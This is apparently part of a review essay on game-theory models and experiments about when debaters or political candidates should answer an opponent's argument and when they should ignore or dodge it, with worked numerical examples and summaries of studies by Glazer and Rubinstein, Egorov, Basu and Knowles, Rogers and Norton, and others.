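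If debater 2 answers fact 1 with fact 3, the judge can tell that fact 2 doesn't favour debater 2, who would have won by raising it. Facts 1 and 2 therefore favour debater 1, and fact 3 favours debater 2. The judge knows nothing about facts 4 and 5. Debater 1 has the majority unless both of them favour debater 2, so there is a 75% chance that debater 1 deserves to win. The judge is therefore right to count debater 2's reply against them, even though it is true and supports their side.

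A reply with fact 4 or fact 5 is even worse for debater 2. Debater 2 would have used fact 2 or fact 3 if either had been available, so facts 2 and 3 must both favour debater 1. Together with fact 1, that guarantees debater 1 a majority. But if debater 2 answers with fact 2, the chance that debater 1 deserves to win is only 20%. The judge has no reason to abandon the rule after hearing the two facts, because in each case it picks the side that is more likely to deserve to win.

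Glazer and Rubinstein contrast this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners read more into a remark than its literal meaning because they assume the speaker is trying to be helpful. A judge can't assume that about a debater, so the judge in this model infers more from a remark by assuming the debater is trying to win and would have said something better if they could.

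The same inference works with a single speaker. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a model by Fishman and Hagerty (1990) in which a speaker has several equally informative pieces of evidence and may show only one. The listener does best by putting the pieces in order and treating whichever one the speaker shows as an admission that all the earlier ones are unfavourable. In a debate, the natural first item in that order is the argument the opponent has just made.

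The students who chose Manila to answer Bangkok seem to have expected an audience to think like this. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked another 62 students the same question with Amsterdam in place of Bangkok, 78% chose Brussels. The students may have thought that neighbouring cities tend to have similar trends in education, which would make a nearby counterexample more informative.

Glazer and Rubinstein tried to rule this out with a question about television. An expert had written five reports, one for each weekday, saying which of two channels was better that day. The opponent quoted Tuesday's report, and the student could answer with Wednesday's or Thursday's, both of which favoured the student's channel. About 69% of 58 students chose Wednesday's. In another question, a friend praised the musician on the far left of a band. About 66% of students thought it more persuasive to criticise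 the musician next to him than the one fourth from the left.

With only two options, about half the students would have chosen the nearer one by chance, so the preference is clear but not overwhelming. The students also didn't have to explain their choices. They may have expected the audience to treat a distant reply as an admission, or just thought that a reply should sound as if it follows from what came before. Experiments that measure how audiences react to missing replies are better evidence of whether judges treat silence as an admission.

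The theory also doesn't easily explain why a near reply should be better than a distant one. Real judges need rules that people can put into words, and few would use one that pairs fact 2 with facts 3 and 5. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a simpler rule for the city example, under which debater 2 must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the Far East. With this rule, the judge makes seven mistakes. If debater 1 speaks alone and has to show two cities from the same group, the judge makes only four. So a judge who needs a simple rule may do better without a reply.

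In their later note, Glazer and Rubinstein replace the cities with three men and two women. Requiring debater 2 to answer a point about one person with a point about another of the same sex again produces seven mistakes, and so does requiring a point about someone of the opposite sex. When the five individuals stand in a line and debaters can refer only to neighbours and non-neighbours, the best rule does require debater 2 to answer with a neighbour, and it produces five mistakes. The model therefore explains why judges benefit from some shared expectation about what counts as a reply. It gives less reason to think that the expectation must be closeness, although closeness may be the one that occurs to people most easily.

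### Matching an argument and refuting it

Nobody in this model can rebut an argument. All facts are true and count equally, and evidence that education has improved in Manila does nothing to disprove that it has got worse in Bangkok. Debater 2 can only answer debater 1's fact with another fact. The winning reply is closer to the topic than the losing replies, but it doesn't rebut the original argument, so it isn't engagement in the strict sense.

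Glazer and Rubinstein briefly describe a different debate that does allow refutation. Debater 1 claims that three particular facts are favourable, without having to prove it. Debater 2 wins by proving that at least one of them isn't, and otherwise loses. If debater 1 has a majority, they can name three facts that really do favour them, and debater 2 has no way to refute the claim. If debater 1 doesn't have a majority, any list of three must include a false claim, which debater 2 can expose. The judge is right in all 32 combinations and never hears proof of more than one fact. Glazer and Rubinstein set this version aside because they want to study how arguments and counterarguments relate, but it is better support for engagement than their main model. (They also get the judge to the right verdict every time in a version where debaters may concede facts.)

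*Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) develops a similar idea for speakers who can prove only some of what they say. Lipman and Seppi find that surprisingly little proof is needed when the judge knows that the speakers want different outcomes, even if the judge doesn't know much else about their preferences or strategies. In an earlier working paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, they give political debates and trials as examples of interested parties trying to persuade a decision-maker.

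As Glazer and Rubinstein summarise the 1995 paper, there is an equilibrium in which the judge believes one party unless the other refutes the claim. For example, suppose neither debater can prove what grade the reading programme received, but the opponent can disprove any false claim about it. The judge believes whatever grade the defender claims, unless the opponent disproves it, in which case the judge assumes a 1. If the true grade is 3, a defender who claims 5 ends up with 1 instead of the 3 they would have got by telling the truth. The defender therefore does best to be honest, as long as the opponent is ready to disprove a false claim.

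Silence hurts the opponent under this rule, which treats a dropped argument as conceded. If the defender claims a 5 and the opponent doesn't contest it, the judge believes it, however bad the programme was. An opponent who can refute a false claim should therefore do so.

An opponent can't refute a true claim, however, so staying silent does no more harm than trying and failing, and the opponent may do better to use the time on something else. Lipman and Seppi's rule therefore gives debaters a strong reason to answer a strong argument if it is false, but no reason to attack it if it is true. This gives only limited support to the view that a debater should always answer the opponent's best point.

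Unravelling goes further. A debater who can't refute an argument may still be able to show that it matters less than the opponent suggests, and a suspicious judge will assume the worst if the debater doesn't try. The conclusions differ because Lipman and Seppi's judge starts by believing the claim and needs a reason to reject it, while Milgrom's buyer starts by suspecting that the speaker is hiding something.

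### An opponent who points out the dodge

In Milgrom's model, the buyer has to notice without help that the salesman is holding something back. Glazer and Rubinstein's debater 1 likewise cannot comment on debater 2's reply. Most real debates have more than two speeches, so the opponent can tell the judge that an argument went unanswered. The opponent also knows which argument they were relying on, so they are well placed to notice if the debater refuted a weaker version of it.

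Zero-sum judging gives the opponent a reason to speak up, because any penalty the debater suffers is the opponent's gain. But pointing out a dodge uses time that the opponent could have spent on a new argument. Let c be the penalty if the judge notices the missing reply, and p the chance that the judge notices without help. Let a be the value of a new argument, and t the share of its time that the reminder takes up. Pointing out the dodge is worthwhile if

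(1 − p)c > ta.

Suppose the penalty for silence is 4 points, the judge has a 25% chance of noticing the silence without a reminder, a new argument would earn 1 point, and a reminder takes a quarter of the time that the new argument would. The reminder gains the opponent 3 points on average and uses time that could have earned 0.25 points, so the opponent should give it.

This can change whether the debater should have answered the argument. In the earlier worked example, the debater lost 6 points by ignoring the argument, before any penalty, and 7.3 by answering it. If the opponent never mentions the dodge, the average penalty is only 1 point, so ignoring the argument loses 7 points, which is slightly better than answering. If the opponent does mention it, ignoring the argument loses 10, and the debater should answer. A debater who expects an attentive opponent therefore has much less to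 gain from covert avoidance.

The reminder only works if the judge treats silence as an admission. If the judge has no idea whether the debater could have known the answer, as in Shin's model, the penalty might be only 0.2 points. With the other numbers unchanged, the reminder would gain 0.15 points and still give up 0.25, so the opponent would do better to make a new argument. An opponent can draw the judge's attention to the silence, but will find it harder to make the judge suspicious of it. The best they can do is give the judge a reason for suspicion, such as the fact that the debater's own source discusses the objection.

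An opponent may also falsely accuse a debater of ignoring an argument. This is risky because a judge with a transcript or good notes can quickly check whether the debater replied. Settling whether the reply was good enough to count as an answer is harder, and arguing about that could take as much time as the original point.

The last speaker has the most freedom to leave an argument out, because nobody speaks afterward to expose the dodge. The opponent can guard against this by naming the argument in their own last speech and asking the judge to listen for a reply. Doing so also takes up speaking time, and it reminds the last speaker to answer.

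## The case for selective reply

A debater who accepts that silence can hurt their case still doesn't have time to answer everything. In several models from economics and political science, a debater decides argument by argument how to respond, and does best by answering some and skipping others, or at least by answering some much more fully. The models differ on which arguments most deserve a reply.

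### Matching the strength of the opponent's argument

In *Effective Persuasion*, Chen and Olszewski (2014) study a debate between a leader, who speaks first, and a follower. They want to convince the audience of different answers, and each has at most one weak and one strong piece of evidence. A debater who has both must choose which to present. The audience judges what it has heard and infers what the debater held back.

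An example with invented numbers illustrates the follower's choice. Suppose debaters always have some weak evidence, whether or not their side is right, so the audience learns nothing from weak evidence alone. They have strong evidence 80% of the time if their side is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. The audience knows these figures and starts out thinking each side is equally likely to be right.

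The follower can always present weak evidence, which leaves the audience's belief unchanged, or present strong evidence whenever they have it. Under the second policy, belief in the follower's side rises if strong evidence appears and falls if it doesn't, because the audience concludes that the follower had none. The table shows both policies after two openings. The leader either always presents weak evidence, which leaves the audience at even odds, or presents strong evidence, which lowers belief in the follower's side to 0.2.

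| Leader's opening | Belief in the follower's side before the reply | Belief if the follower always replies weakly | Belief if the follower replies strongly when possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 (50% chance) or 0.2 (50% chance) |
| Strong | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 (32% chance) or 0.06 (68% chance) |

In each row, both policies lead to the same average belief. This is true whatever the numbers, because an audience that knows the follower's policy and reasons correctly is right on average. The follower's choice of policy can change how widely the audience's belief spreads around that average, but not the average itself.

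Whether the follower wants a wide spread depends on the payoff they attach to each level of belief. A wide spread helps a debater where each further rise in belief is worth more than the last (a convex payoff) and hurts where each further rise is worth less (a concave payoff). Chen and Olszewski assume payoffs that are convex below the audience's starting belief, which is even odds in this example, and concave above it. They also assume loss aversion, so a fall below the starting belief hurts the debater more than an equal rise helps.

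Under these conditions, the follower should respond weakly to a weak argument and strongly to a strong one. After a weak opening, responding strongly is a gamble with an equal possible gain and loss, which a loss-averse debater will refuse. After a strong opening, the follower is already well behind and in the convex region, where a chance of getting back to even odds is worth the risk of falling from 0.2 to 0.06. Chen and Olszewski also find that the leader should give precedence to the weaker argument. They get similar results when debaters choose between independent and correlated arguments.

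A "response" in this model is just the follower's own evidence. As in Glazer and Rubinstein's debates about cities, nobody rebuts anything. A follower who responds to a strong point about cost with an equally strong point about fairness, without rebutting the point about cost, is following the advice. The model also rules out silence, so it can't show whether a poor reply is better than none.

Weak replies are also hard to sustain. If the audience expects weak evidence whatever the follower has, a follower with strong evidence can present it and raise belief to 0.8. Every such follower would be tempted to do this, so the policy would not last. In the simplest version of the model, a weak reply therefore works only if the follower can commit to it in advance or has a reputation for holding back. A debater who faces the same judges all season might build that reputation, but one who meets a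 judge once probably can't.

### When one debater's gain is the other's loss

Zero-sum judging removes part of the reason for a weak reply. The deduction that follows is the author's own. Let p be the audience's belief in a debater's side, and suppose both debaters have the same payoff function, u(p). The opponent's payoff is then u(1 − p), and if the two payoffs always add up to the same total,

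u(p) + u(1 − p) = 2u(½).

A rise from even odds therefore gains a debater exactly as much as an equal fall would cost:

u(½ + x) − u(½) = u(½) − u(½ − x).

This rules out loss aversion. A gamble with even odds of an equal rise or fall has the same average payoff as staying put, so strong and weak replies to a weak argument have the same average payoff.

For example, suppose three people decide the debate by majority vote, and each independently votes for the follower with probability p. The follower wins if all three do so or if exactly two do, which has probability

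p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The follower's chance of winning is 10.4% at a belief of 0.2, 50% at 0.5 and 89.6% at 0.8. After a weak opening, a weak reply gives the follower a 50% chance. The strong policy gives either 10.4% or 89.6% with equal probability, which also averages 50%.

The advice to answer a strong opening with a strong reply still holds, because it depends only on payoffs being convex below even odds. After a strong opening, a weak reply leaves the follower with a 10.4% chance of winning. A strong reply gives them a 32% chance of returning to even odds and a 68% chance of falling to a belief of 0.06, where they would win only 1% of the time, for an overall 16.7% chance of winning.

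The tie after a weak opening depends on the audience still being at even odds. If the audience expected the leader to use strong evidence whenever possible, a weak opening would raise belief in the follower's side to 80%. A weak reply would then keep the follower's chance of winning at 89.6%, while the strong policy would lower it to 83.3%. So a follower who is already ahead has a reason to give a weak reply, even under zero-sum judging.

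Different payoff functions can also break the tie. Suppose a single judge names the side they think more likely to be right, and the follower wins if the judge is exactly undecided. After a weak opening, a weak reply always wins, while the strong policy wins only half the time. If the leader wins when the judge is undecided, a weak reply always loses and the strong policy still wins half the time. The payoffs add up to a constant under both rules, but the follower's better choice depends on which side wins when the judge is undecided.

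### Following the opponent or changing the subject

Candidates in an election also choose what to talk about. In the working paper *Single-Issue Campaigns and Multidimensional Politics*, Egorov (2015) considers when the second candidate to speak should stay on the first one's subject. In the model, an incumbent and a challenger each have one competence level between 0 and 1 on the economy and another on foreign policy. Voters care about the sum of a candidate's two levels, but only that candidate knows them. The incumbent chooses one issue to campaign on, and the challenger then chooses the same issue or the other one.

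Egorov assumes that voters learn more when candidates discuss the same issue, because each can check the other's claims. In 2008, for example, when John McCain tried to distance himself from George W. Bush, Barack Obama responded by repeating that McCain had voted with Bush 90% of the time. In Egorov's model, when both candidates talk about the economy, voters learn exactly how competent each is on it. When they talk about different issues, voters learn each candidate's competence on their chosen issue with probability µ, and otherwise learn only which issues the candidates chose.

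A candidate's chance of winning rises linearly with the voters' estimate of their competence, so a wider spread of beliefs does not in itself help the candidate. The choice of issue still matters because candidates already know their own competence when they choose. Chen and Olszewski's follower, by contrast, does best by committing to a policy before knowing what evidence will be available.

Suppose the incumbent talks about the economy and voters expect every challenger to do the same. The challenger with the most to gain from changing the subject has a competence of 0 on the economy and 1 on foreign policy. If this challenger also talks about the economy, voters see the 0 and guess an average 0.5 for foreign policy, so their estimate of the sum is 0.5. If the challenger changes the subject, voters may assume the worst about anything they don't learn. Their estimate is then 1 if the message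 gets through and 0 if it doesn't, so it averages µ, the probability that the message gets through.

When µ is at most ½, always following is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no candidate gains by changing strategy alone. If µ is 0.25, there are also equilibria in which the challenger follows only if their competence on the economy is above some cutoff, which can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Egorov focuses on the equilibrium where everybody follows because it is the best one for voters.

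When µ is above ½, there is only one equilibrium. The incumbent chooses their own better issue, and the challenger's choice depends on how competent they are on both issues. If µ is 0.8 and the incumbent has chosen the economy, Egorov's formula has the challenger follow only if

economic competence > 0.5 × foreign-policy competence + 0.289.

The next table applies this to five challengers. The last two columns, calculated from the model, give the voters' average estimate of the sum of each challenger's two levels of competence.

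| Economy | Foreign policy | Estimate if the challenger follows | Estimate if the challenger changes the subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.40 | 1.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.59 |

A challenger who is very good at both follows, and one who is poor at both changes the subject. The poor challenger, whose true total is 0.6, benefits when the message fails to get through, because voters then assume the average total for everyone who changes the subject, which is 0.87. The share of all challengers who change the subject peaks at 54%, when µ is 0.8.

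Unravelling fails here because the challenger has something else worth saying. Before the campaign, voters expect the challenger's competence on the economy to be 0.5. If the challenger avoids the economy and reveals a competence of 0.9 on foreign policy, voters lower their estimate for the economy to 0.37. If the challenger reveals only 0.3 on foreign policy, they lower it to 0.22. Voters penalize a dodge less when the candidate uses the time well, because they can see a good reason for it. Egorov suggests that this is why candidates often get away with dodging questions in debates, while voters severely punish those who dodge and then say something unimportant.

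In the earlier worked example, the penalty for silence, c, and the value of a fresh point, a, were separate numbers. Egorov's model connects them, because a better fresh point also reduces the penalty. A debater with excellent fresh points therefore has two reasons to leave an argument unanswered that a debater with only minor points left does not have.

### How far this carries over to debates

Egorov begins the paper with Riker's remark that campaigns, unlike school debates or courtroom disputes, have no judge, and each side decides for itself what needs a response. A debate judge may have firm rules about relevance, in which case changing the subject could hurt a debater much more than it hurts a candidate in the model, where voters care equally about both issues.

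The model also omits a reason for ignoring a good argument, because its challenger knows which issue the incumbent has chosen but not how competent the incumbent is on it. Egorov says that this simplification prevents candidates from deliberately jamming an opponent's message that they know is strong. A debater who has just heard the opponent's best argument knows roughly how strong it is. If a reply would test the argument and show that it holds up, the debater may prefer to leave the judge unsure. But this works only if the judge doubts unchallenged claims, and WUDC's rule on unrebutted arguments discourages such doubt.

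In another version of the model, the incumbent may get a chance to switch to the challenger's issue after the challenger has changed the subject. Incumbents who are good at both issues switch. Voters know that the incumbent started with their better issue, so a good performance on the other one implies that they are at least as good on the first. When µ is 1, incumbents switch if they are more than half as competent on their weaker issue as on their stronger one. Switching to the opponent's issue can therefore be a sign of strength.

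Selective reply doesn't necessarily leave voters worse off. In the original version of the model, when the challenger always follows, voters get 62.5% of the benefit of full information. If µ is just above ½, challengers start changing the subject and the figure drops to 56%, but it reaches 75% when µ is 1. If both candidates must instead discuss an issue picked at random, voters get only 50%. They then always learn how competent both candidates are on that issue, but they can't learn anything from the candidates' choice of issue.

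### Replies that open further topics

A reply can also change what the opponent says next. Barberà and Gerber (2023), in *(Not) Addressing Issues in Electoral Campaigns*, model two candidates who can raise issues or reply to the opponent's position on an issue the opponent has raised. Either move may change which issues come up later, so the candidates judge it by the vote share they expect at the end of the campaign rather than by its immediate effect.

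Suppose a reply about taxes would gain a candidate 2 points but let the opponent bring up pensions, which would lose the candidate 3. The reply would leave the candidate 1 point worse off than silence, unless they had an answer on pensions that won back 2 points, in which case they would finish 1 point ahead. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a debater can't judge a reply without considering the next two or three moves.

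Most game-theory models of debate fix the order of moves. In Egorov's model, for example, the incumbent chooses an issue before the challenger. Barberà and Gerber use a new concept of equilibrium that doesn't need a fixed order to derive which topics each candidate will discuss and when. Their approach suits campaigns, where either candidate can speak at any time. This flexibility matters less in a formal debate, where the rules fix the order of speeches, although debaters can still choose the order of points within a speech.

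In Barberà and Gerber's model, candidates may converge on the same issues or choose different ones, depending on the circumstances. This flexibility makes the model hard to test. Basu and Knowles (2025), in *The Revelation Incentive for Issue Engagement in Campaigns*, point out that it can account for essentially any pattern of shared and separate issues and isn't tied to a particular theory of how campaigns affect votes. The model gives debaters a reason to think ahead, but no general rule about which arguments to answer.

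### Telling voters where a party stands

Basu and Knowles offer a more specific reason for a party to discuss its opponent's best issue: voters may not know the party's position on it. They assume that positions are fixed, since activists, donors and allied organisations make them hard to change during a campaign, so parties can choose only how much to emphasise each issue. Emphasising an issue makes more voters care about it, which is the reason Riker and Simon gave for avoiding an opponent's strong ground. But it also tells voters the party's position, and Basu and Knowles call the benefit of doing so the "revelation incentive".

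Voters in the model are ambiguity averse. They judge a party by the worst position it could have, instead of assigning probabilities to the positions it might hold. A voter who cares about health policy and knows only one party's position on it will therefore never vote for a party whose position is unknown.

Suppose 30% of voters prefer party A's health policy and 70% prefer party B's, while the shares are reversed on taxes. Twenty voters already care about health but know only B's policy. They all vote for B, although six would prefer A's policy if they knew it. By talking about health, A wins those six votes. But this also leads ten other voters, who know both parties' policies, to decide on the basis of health instead of taxes, so A gets three of their votes instead of seven. A gains six votes and loses four, so it should talk about health even though most voters prefer B's health policy.

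If only ten voters had initially cared about health, A would have gained three votes and lost four, and so would have done better to avoid the subject. The revelation incentive is therefore strongest on issues that are already important to voters. Basu and Knowles prove that, under some restrictive assumptions about what voters know, every party discusses every issue. Parties give more attention to important issues and to those where they have a comparative advantage. If one issue is far more important than the others, every party talks mainly about it, whatever its position. The revelation incentive also dominates when voters' priorities are hard to change, which Basu and Knowles expect late in an election cycle. They cite a Danish study by Seeberg (2020), which found that parties focused more on their own best issues early in the cycle and turned to the issues already on the political agenda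 as the election approached.

This fit with the evidence is encouraging, but it isn't an independent test, because Basu and Knowles built the model to explain patterns that researchers had already found. The prediction that every party discusses every issue also depends heavily on the assumption that a party's chance of reaching voters on an issue rises extremely steeply with the first small amount of attention the party gives it, and then levels off. Under that assumption, a party achieves a lot by saying a little about an issue, so it rarely makes sense to say nothing.

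The proof also requires that each voter sees at most one party's campaign on one issue, which is unrealistic. Basu and Knowles relaxed this assumption in numerical simulations with two parties and two issues, and got very similar results. They also tried voters who weigh probabilities in the usual way instead of fearing the worst. The results were again similar, except when the parties' positions were relatively extreme.

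There is some direct evidence that voters dislike not knowing a party's position. *The Clarity Incentive for Issue Engagement in Campaigns* (Basu and Knowles, 2018), an earlier version of the work, used the British Conservatives' unexpected election victory in May 2015, which made a referendum on EU membership much more likely. Just before the election, 0.7% of survey respondents named the EU as the country's most important issue. A year later, 9.5% did. If uncertainty about a party's position matters more on important issues, uncertainty about the EU should have hurt parties more over this period.

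Basu and Knowles surveyed 7,237 people repeatedly and compared each person's answers over time. People who couldn't say where a party stood on the EU were less likely to say they would ever vote for it, and this link was much stronger after the election. People may not bother to learn about parties they dislike, which could explain why uncertainty goes with low support, but not why the link got stronger once the EU became more important.

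However, the survey recorded what voters knew, not whether a party had avoided the subject. A party can talk a lot about an issue and still leave voters unsure, especially if it is as divided as the Conservatives were over Europe. The findings suggest that parties lose support when voters are uncertain, but don't show how much support a party could win back by answering.

Parties might also discuss an opponent's issue to improve their standing on it. Basu and Knowles describe a 2020 model by Denter in which the more a candidate campaigns on an issue, the better voters think the candidate is at handling it. The model also predicts that candidates will talk about issues that are already important, even unfavourable ones. A brief, clear statement may be enough if the candidate's aim is to reveal a position, but a candidate who wants to persuade voters has to keep returning to the issue.

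A revealing reply doesn't have to be completely precise. In an extension of their model, Basu and Knowles let parties choose how precise their messages are. They find that parties prefer to be slightly vague, so that they can give different voters slightly different impressions of their position. The parties still divide their attention between issues in much the same way. Such vagueness would be riskier in a debate with a single judge, who hears everything the debater says.

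Judges may not know how a debater would deal with a particular problem. Suppose a team proposes a carbon tax, and the opponents' best argument is that it would hurt poor households. If the team says nothing, a pessimistic judge will assume that the plan does nothing for those households. The team can correct that assumption in one sentence by explaining that the revenue would pay for rebates, even if the judge still thinks the rebates are too small. This leaves most of the speech for other arguments.

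## Whether human audiences notice and punish a missing reply

Leaving an argument unanswered hurts a debater only if the judge notices and thinks worse of the debater for it. A listener may lose track of what the opponent argued, or may notice the missing reply but consider it unimportant. The buyer in Milgrom's model makes neither mistake, but experiments suggest that many people make one or the other.

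### Too much trust in silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) turns the unravelling argument into a laboratory game much like the audit example. A sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and can either show it to a receiver or show nothing, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher one.

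If receivers assumed the worst, senders would do best to reveal every number above 1. In the experiment, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when they saw nothing.

Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average and closely matched how much the senders withheld, so withholding was a reasonable response to a lenient audience. Receivers' guesses also followed their stated beliefs. Their errors came mostly from believing too generous an explanation for silence, rather than from suspecting the worst and failing to act on it.

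Hiding a bad grade can help the defender even if only part of the audience ignores the silence. Suppose half of a large panel ignores it and still estimates the audit grade at 3, while the other half correctly works out which grades the defender would hide. If the defender hides a 1 or a 2, the careful half estimates 1.5, so the panel's average estimate is 2.25, which is better for the defender than showing either grade. Hiding a 2 helps only if more than a third of the panel is trusting, because otherwise the average is 2 or lower.

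The excessive trust appeared when receivers had no repeated feedback. Debate judges rarely get any, because nobody tells them afterwards whether the silent team had an answer. A judge who hears the same motion several times can learn more, because other teams' replies show what the silent team could have said.

Receivers in the game should have found it easy to be suspicious, because they knew that the sender had the number and they had nothing else to pay attention to. In a debate, the audience may be distracted by other points, or may assume, as Shin's arbitrator might, that the silent side doesn't know the answer. The game also had no opponent to point out that the sender was hiding something, and a number is much simpler than an argument. The experiment is good evidence that people infer too little from silence by themselves, but it didn't test how they would respond to an opponent's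 complaint.

### Answering a different question

Listeners can also miss that a speaker hasn't replied. In *The Artful Dodger* (2011), Rogers and Norton report four studies of speakers who answer a question other than the one they were asked. When the two questions were similar, listeners could miss the dodge, and they then rated the speaker no more negatively for it.

Listeners did notice when the speaker strayed too far from the question. In an account of the research written for The Jury Expert, a publication for trial consultants, listeners judged a speaker untrustworthy, dishonest and unlikable when he responded to a question about the War on Terror by talking about healthcare.

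Rogers and Norton's explanation is that listeners are usually deciding whether they like the speaker, without checking whether each answer fits its question. Listeners also have a lot to take in. Harvard Magazine's *Todd Rogers studies how people dodge questions without being detected* (2012) gives the example of a presidential debate, where viewers follow body language, facial expressions and likability as well as the words. By the end of an answer, they may not remember the question well enough to compare the two.

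Two of the studies changed what listeners paid attention to. In one, Rogers and Norton guided listeners to look for dodges, and the listeners rated dodging speakers more negatively. In the other, they kept the question visible during the answer, which helped listeners detect the dodge. Rogers recommends that television producers do the same. The reminder is easy to provide and doesn't require viewers to know more about the subject.

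In another study, listeners rated a speaker who fluently answered a similar question more positively than one who hesitantly answered the actual question. This suggests that a debater who can give only a halting reply to the opponent's best argument might be rated lower than one who fluently answers a similar argument instead. But the two speakers differed in fluency as well as in whether they answered the question, so the comparison doesn't show that dodging itself improved the rating. A fluent answer to the actual question might have been rated at least as highly.

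These results suggest another reason why a nearby reply might work better than a distant one. Rogers and Norton's listeners may have mistaken the nearby reply for an answer, whereas Glazer and Rubinstein's judge draws an inference from the distant reply. The advice to a debater who wants to avoid an argument is similar in both cases, but a reminder of what the opponent said would stop only the inattentive judge from being fooled.

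Whether a debater does better by dodging an argument can depend on how likely the judge is to notice. With the figures from the earlier worked example and a 4-point penalty for a noticed dodge, answering is better only if that chance is more than about one third. The chance might stay below that level for a covert dodge before a distracted audience, but probably not for an obvious change of subject.

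A debate differs from these studies in ways that mostly make avoidance harder. Judges who write down each argument have a reminder of what needs a reply, much as listeners did when the question was on the screen. The opponent also has a reason to direct the judges' attention to what is missing, much as the researchers did. But the studies measured how listeners rated a speaker. A judge might dislike a speaker for dodging and still think the speaker won, particularly if the judge is supposed to assess arguments and not character.

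### Raising an objection and refuting it

Research on persuasive messages more directly compares ignoring opposing arguments with addressing them. A one-sided message gives only the arguments for its own position, while a two-sided message also mentions opposing arguments and may or may not refute them. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, combined roughly a hundred comparisons of the two.

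Messages that refuted opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of about 0.08. Messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average correlation of about −0.05. If half of all listeners were persuaded overall, the first correlation would correspond to persuading 54% with a refutational message and 46% with a one-sided one. The second would correspond to persuading 47.5% with a message that left the opposing arguments unrefuted and 52.5% with a one-sided one.

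| Treatment of the opposing argument | Listeners persuaded | Listeners persuaded by the one-sided message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mention it and refute it | 54% | 46% |
| Mention it without refuting it | 47.5% | 52.5% |

Both effects are small, but their directions fit the worked example, in which a reply has to make up for the attention it draws to the opposing argument. Discussing an opposing argument can backfire, as the case for avoidance holds, but the results suggest that whether it does depends on the quality of the reply.

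Advertising was a partial exception. Mentioning a drawback without refuting it didn't make advertisements less persuasive on average, and it made them more credible. Consumers may expect an advertisement to leave out every fault, so an admission surprises them. A debate audience expects the other side to point out faults, so it may give a debater less credit for admitting one.

These findings are hard to apply to debate, mainly because people who hear a one-sided message may never hear the opposing argument, while a debate audience has already heard it from the opponent. A debater who mentions the argument again therefore draws less new attention to it than a speaker who introduces it, and a refutation has more lost support to win back. Both differences make the case for replying stronger in a debate than in the meta-analysis.

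However, people who write a refutational message can choose which objections to include, and they have reason to choose ones they can answer well. A debater facing the opponent's strongest argument doesn't have that choice. The average benefit of refuting a convenient objection could therefore be larger than the benefit of attempting to refute the strongest one.

### Debates with an audience vote

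Oxford-style debates have an active opponent and an audience that picks the winner. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) analysed 108 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared. The audience votes before and after each debate, and the side that gains more support wins. Both sides give prepared speeches, then hold a discussion in which they can respond to one another.

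Zhang and colleagues identified each side's talking points by finding the words it used much more than its opponents did in the opening speeches, then tracked those words through the discussion. Winners tended to take up their opponents' points more, while losers tended to keep promoting their own. Using these patterns, the researchers predicted the winner in a little under two thirds of debates, whereas guessing would get half right.

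This is some of the best evidence for engagement, because it comes from real debates with a zero-sum result. But winners may also engage more because they have the better case. A debater with good answers has more reason to give them, and might have won without giving them.

Some invented figures show how large a difference this could produce. Suppose that one side in every debate has the better case and wins 70% of the time, whether or not it engages. Sides with the better case engage heavily in 80% of debates, and sides with the worse case in 40%. Then 68% of winners and 52% of losers will have engaged heavily, even though engagement never changed a result. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign debaters to answer an argument or skip it.

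Like overlap in campaign advertising, the measure counts words rather than replies. A debater who repeats an opponent's phrase to mock it, or who attacks only the opponent's weakest example, can seem as engaged as one who answers the main argument. The measure also doesn't identify which point was strongest. The result is therefore stronger evidence for devoting the discussion to the opponent's case than for answering any particular argument.

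### What debaters choose when they know the payoffs

If avoidance lost debaters votes, experience might teach them to stop, but one experiment gives some reason to doubt that they learn this well. *An Experimental Study Of An Application Of Game Theory* (Kell, 1969), a University of Southern California dissertation, tested how college debaters choose arguments when they know how many judges each choice could win.

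The final sample was 36 men from 19 colleges, none of whom reported knowing any game theory. Each played 64 rounds on paper against an opponent whose moves a computer had fixed in advance. In every round, the debater chose between a "need" case, which argues that a serious problem requires a change of policy, and an "advantage" case, which argues that a new policy would be better than the current one. A grid showed how three judges would vote for each combination of choices.

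In half the rounds, one choice led to a 3–0 win or a 0–3 loss, depending on the opponent's move, while the other led to a 2–1 win or a 1–2 loss. In the remaining rounds, one choice led to a 3–0 win or a 1–2 loss, and the other led to a 2–1 win or a 0–3 loss. After each round, the debaters learned the opponent's choice.

Kell hypothesized, based on Riker's work on political coalitions, that rational debaters would choose only "minimum winning arguments", which would secure as many judges as possible at the lowest risk. He rejected the hypothesis because only nine of the 36 debaters came close to behaving that way. The table gives his four groups, with average wins calculated from the debaters' individual records.

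| Kell's name for the group | Debaters | Average wins in 64 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizers | 13 | 54.3 |
| Minimizers (the predicted behaviour) | 9 | 35.0 |
| Inefficient winners | 6 | 31.8 |
| Gamblers | 8 | 25.0 |

The most successful group, the maximizers, departed from the prediction by exploiting their computer opponent. The computer always made the move that allowed the debater a 2–1 win, so anyone who spotted the pattern could win every round. One debater won 63 rounds and another won only 5. The maximizers were the only group whose play changed significantly between the first and second halves of the experiment.

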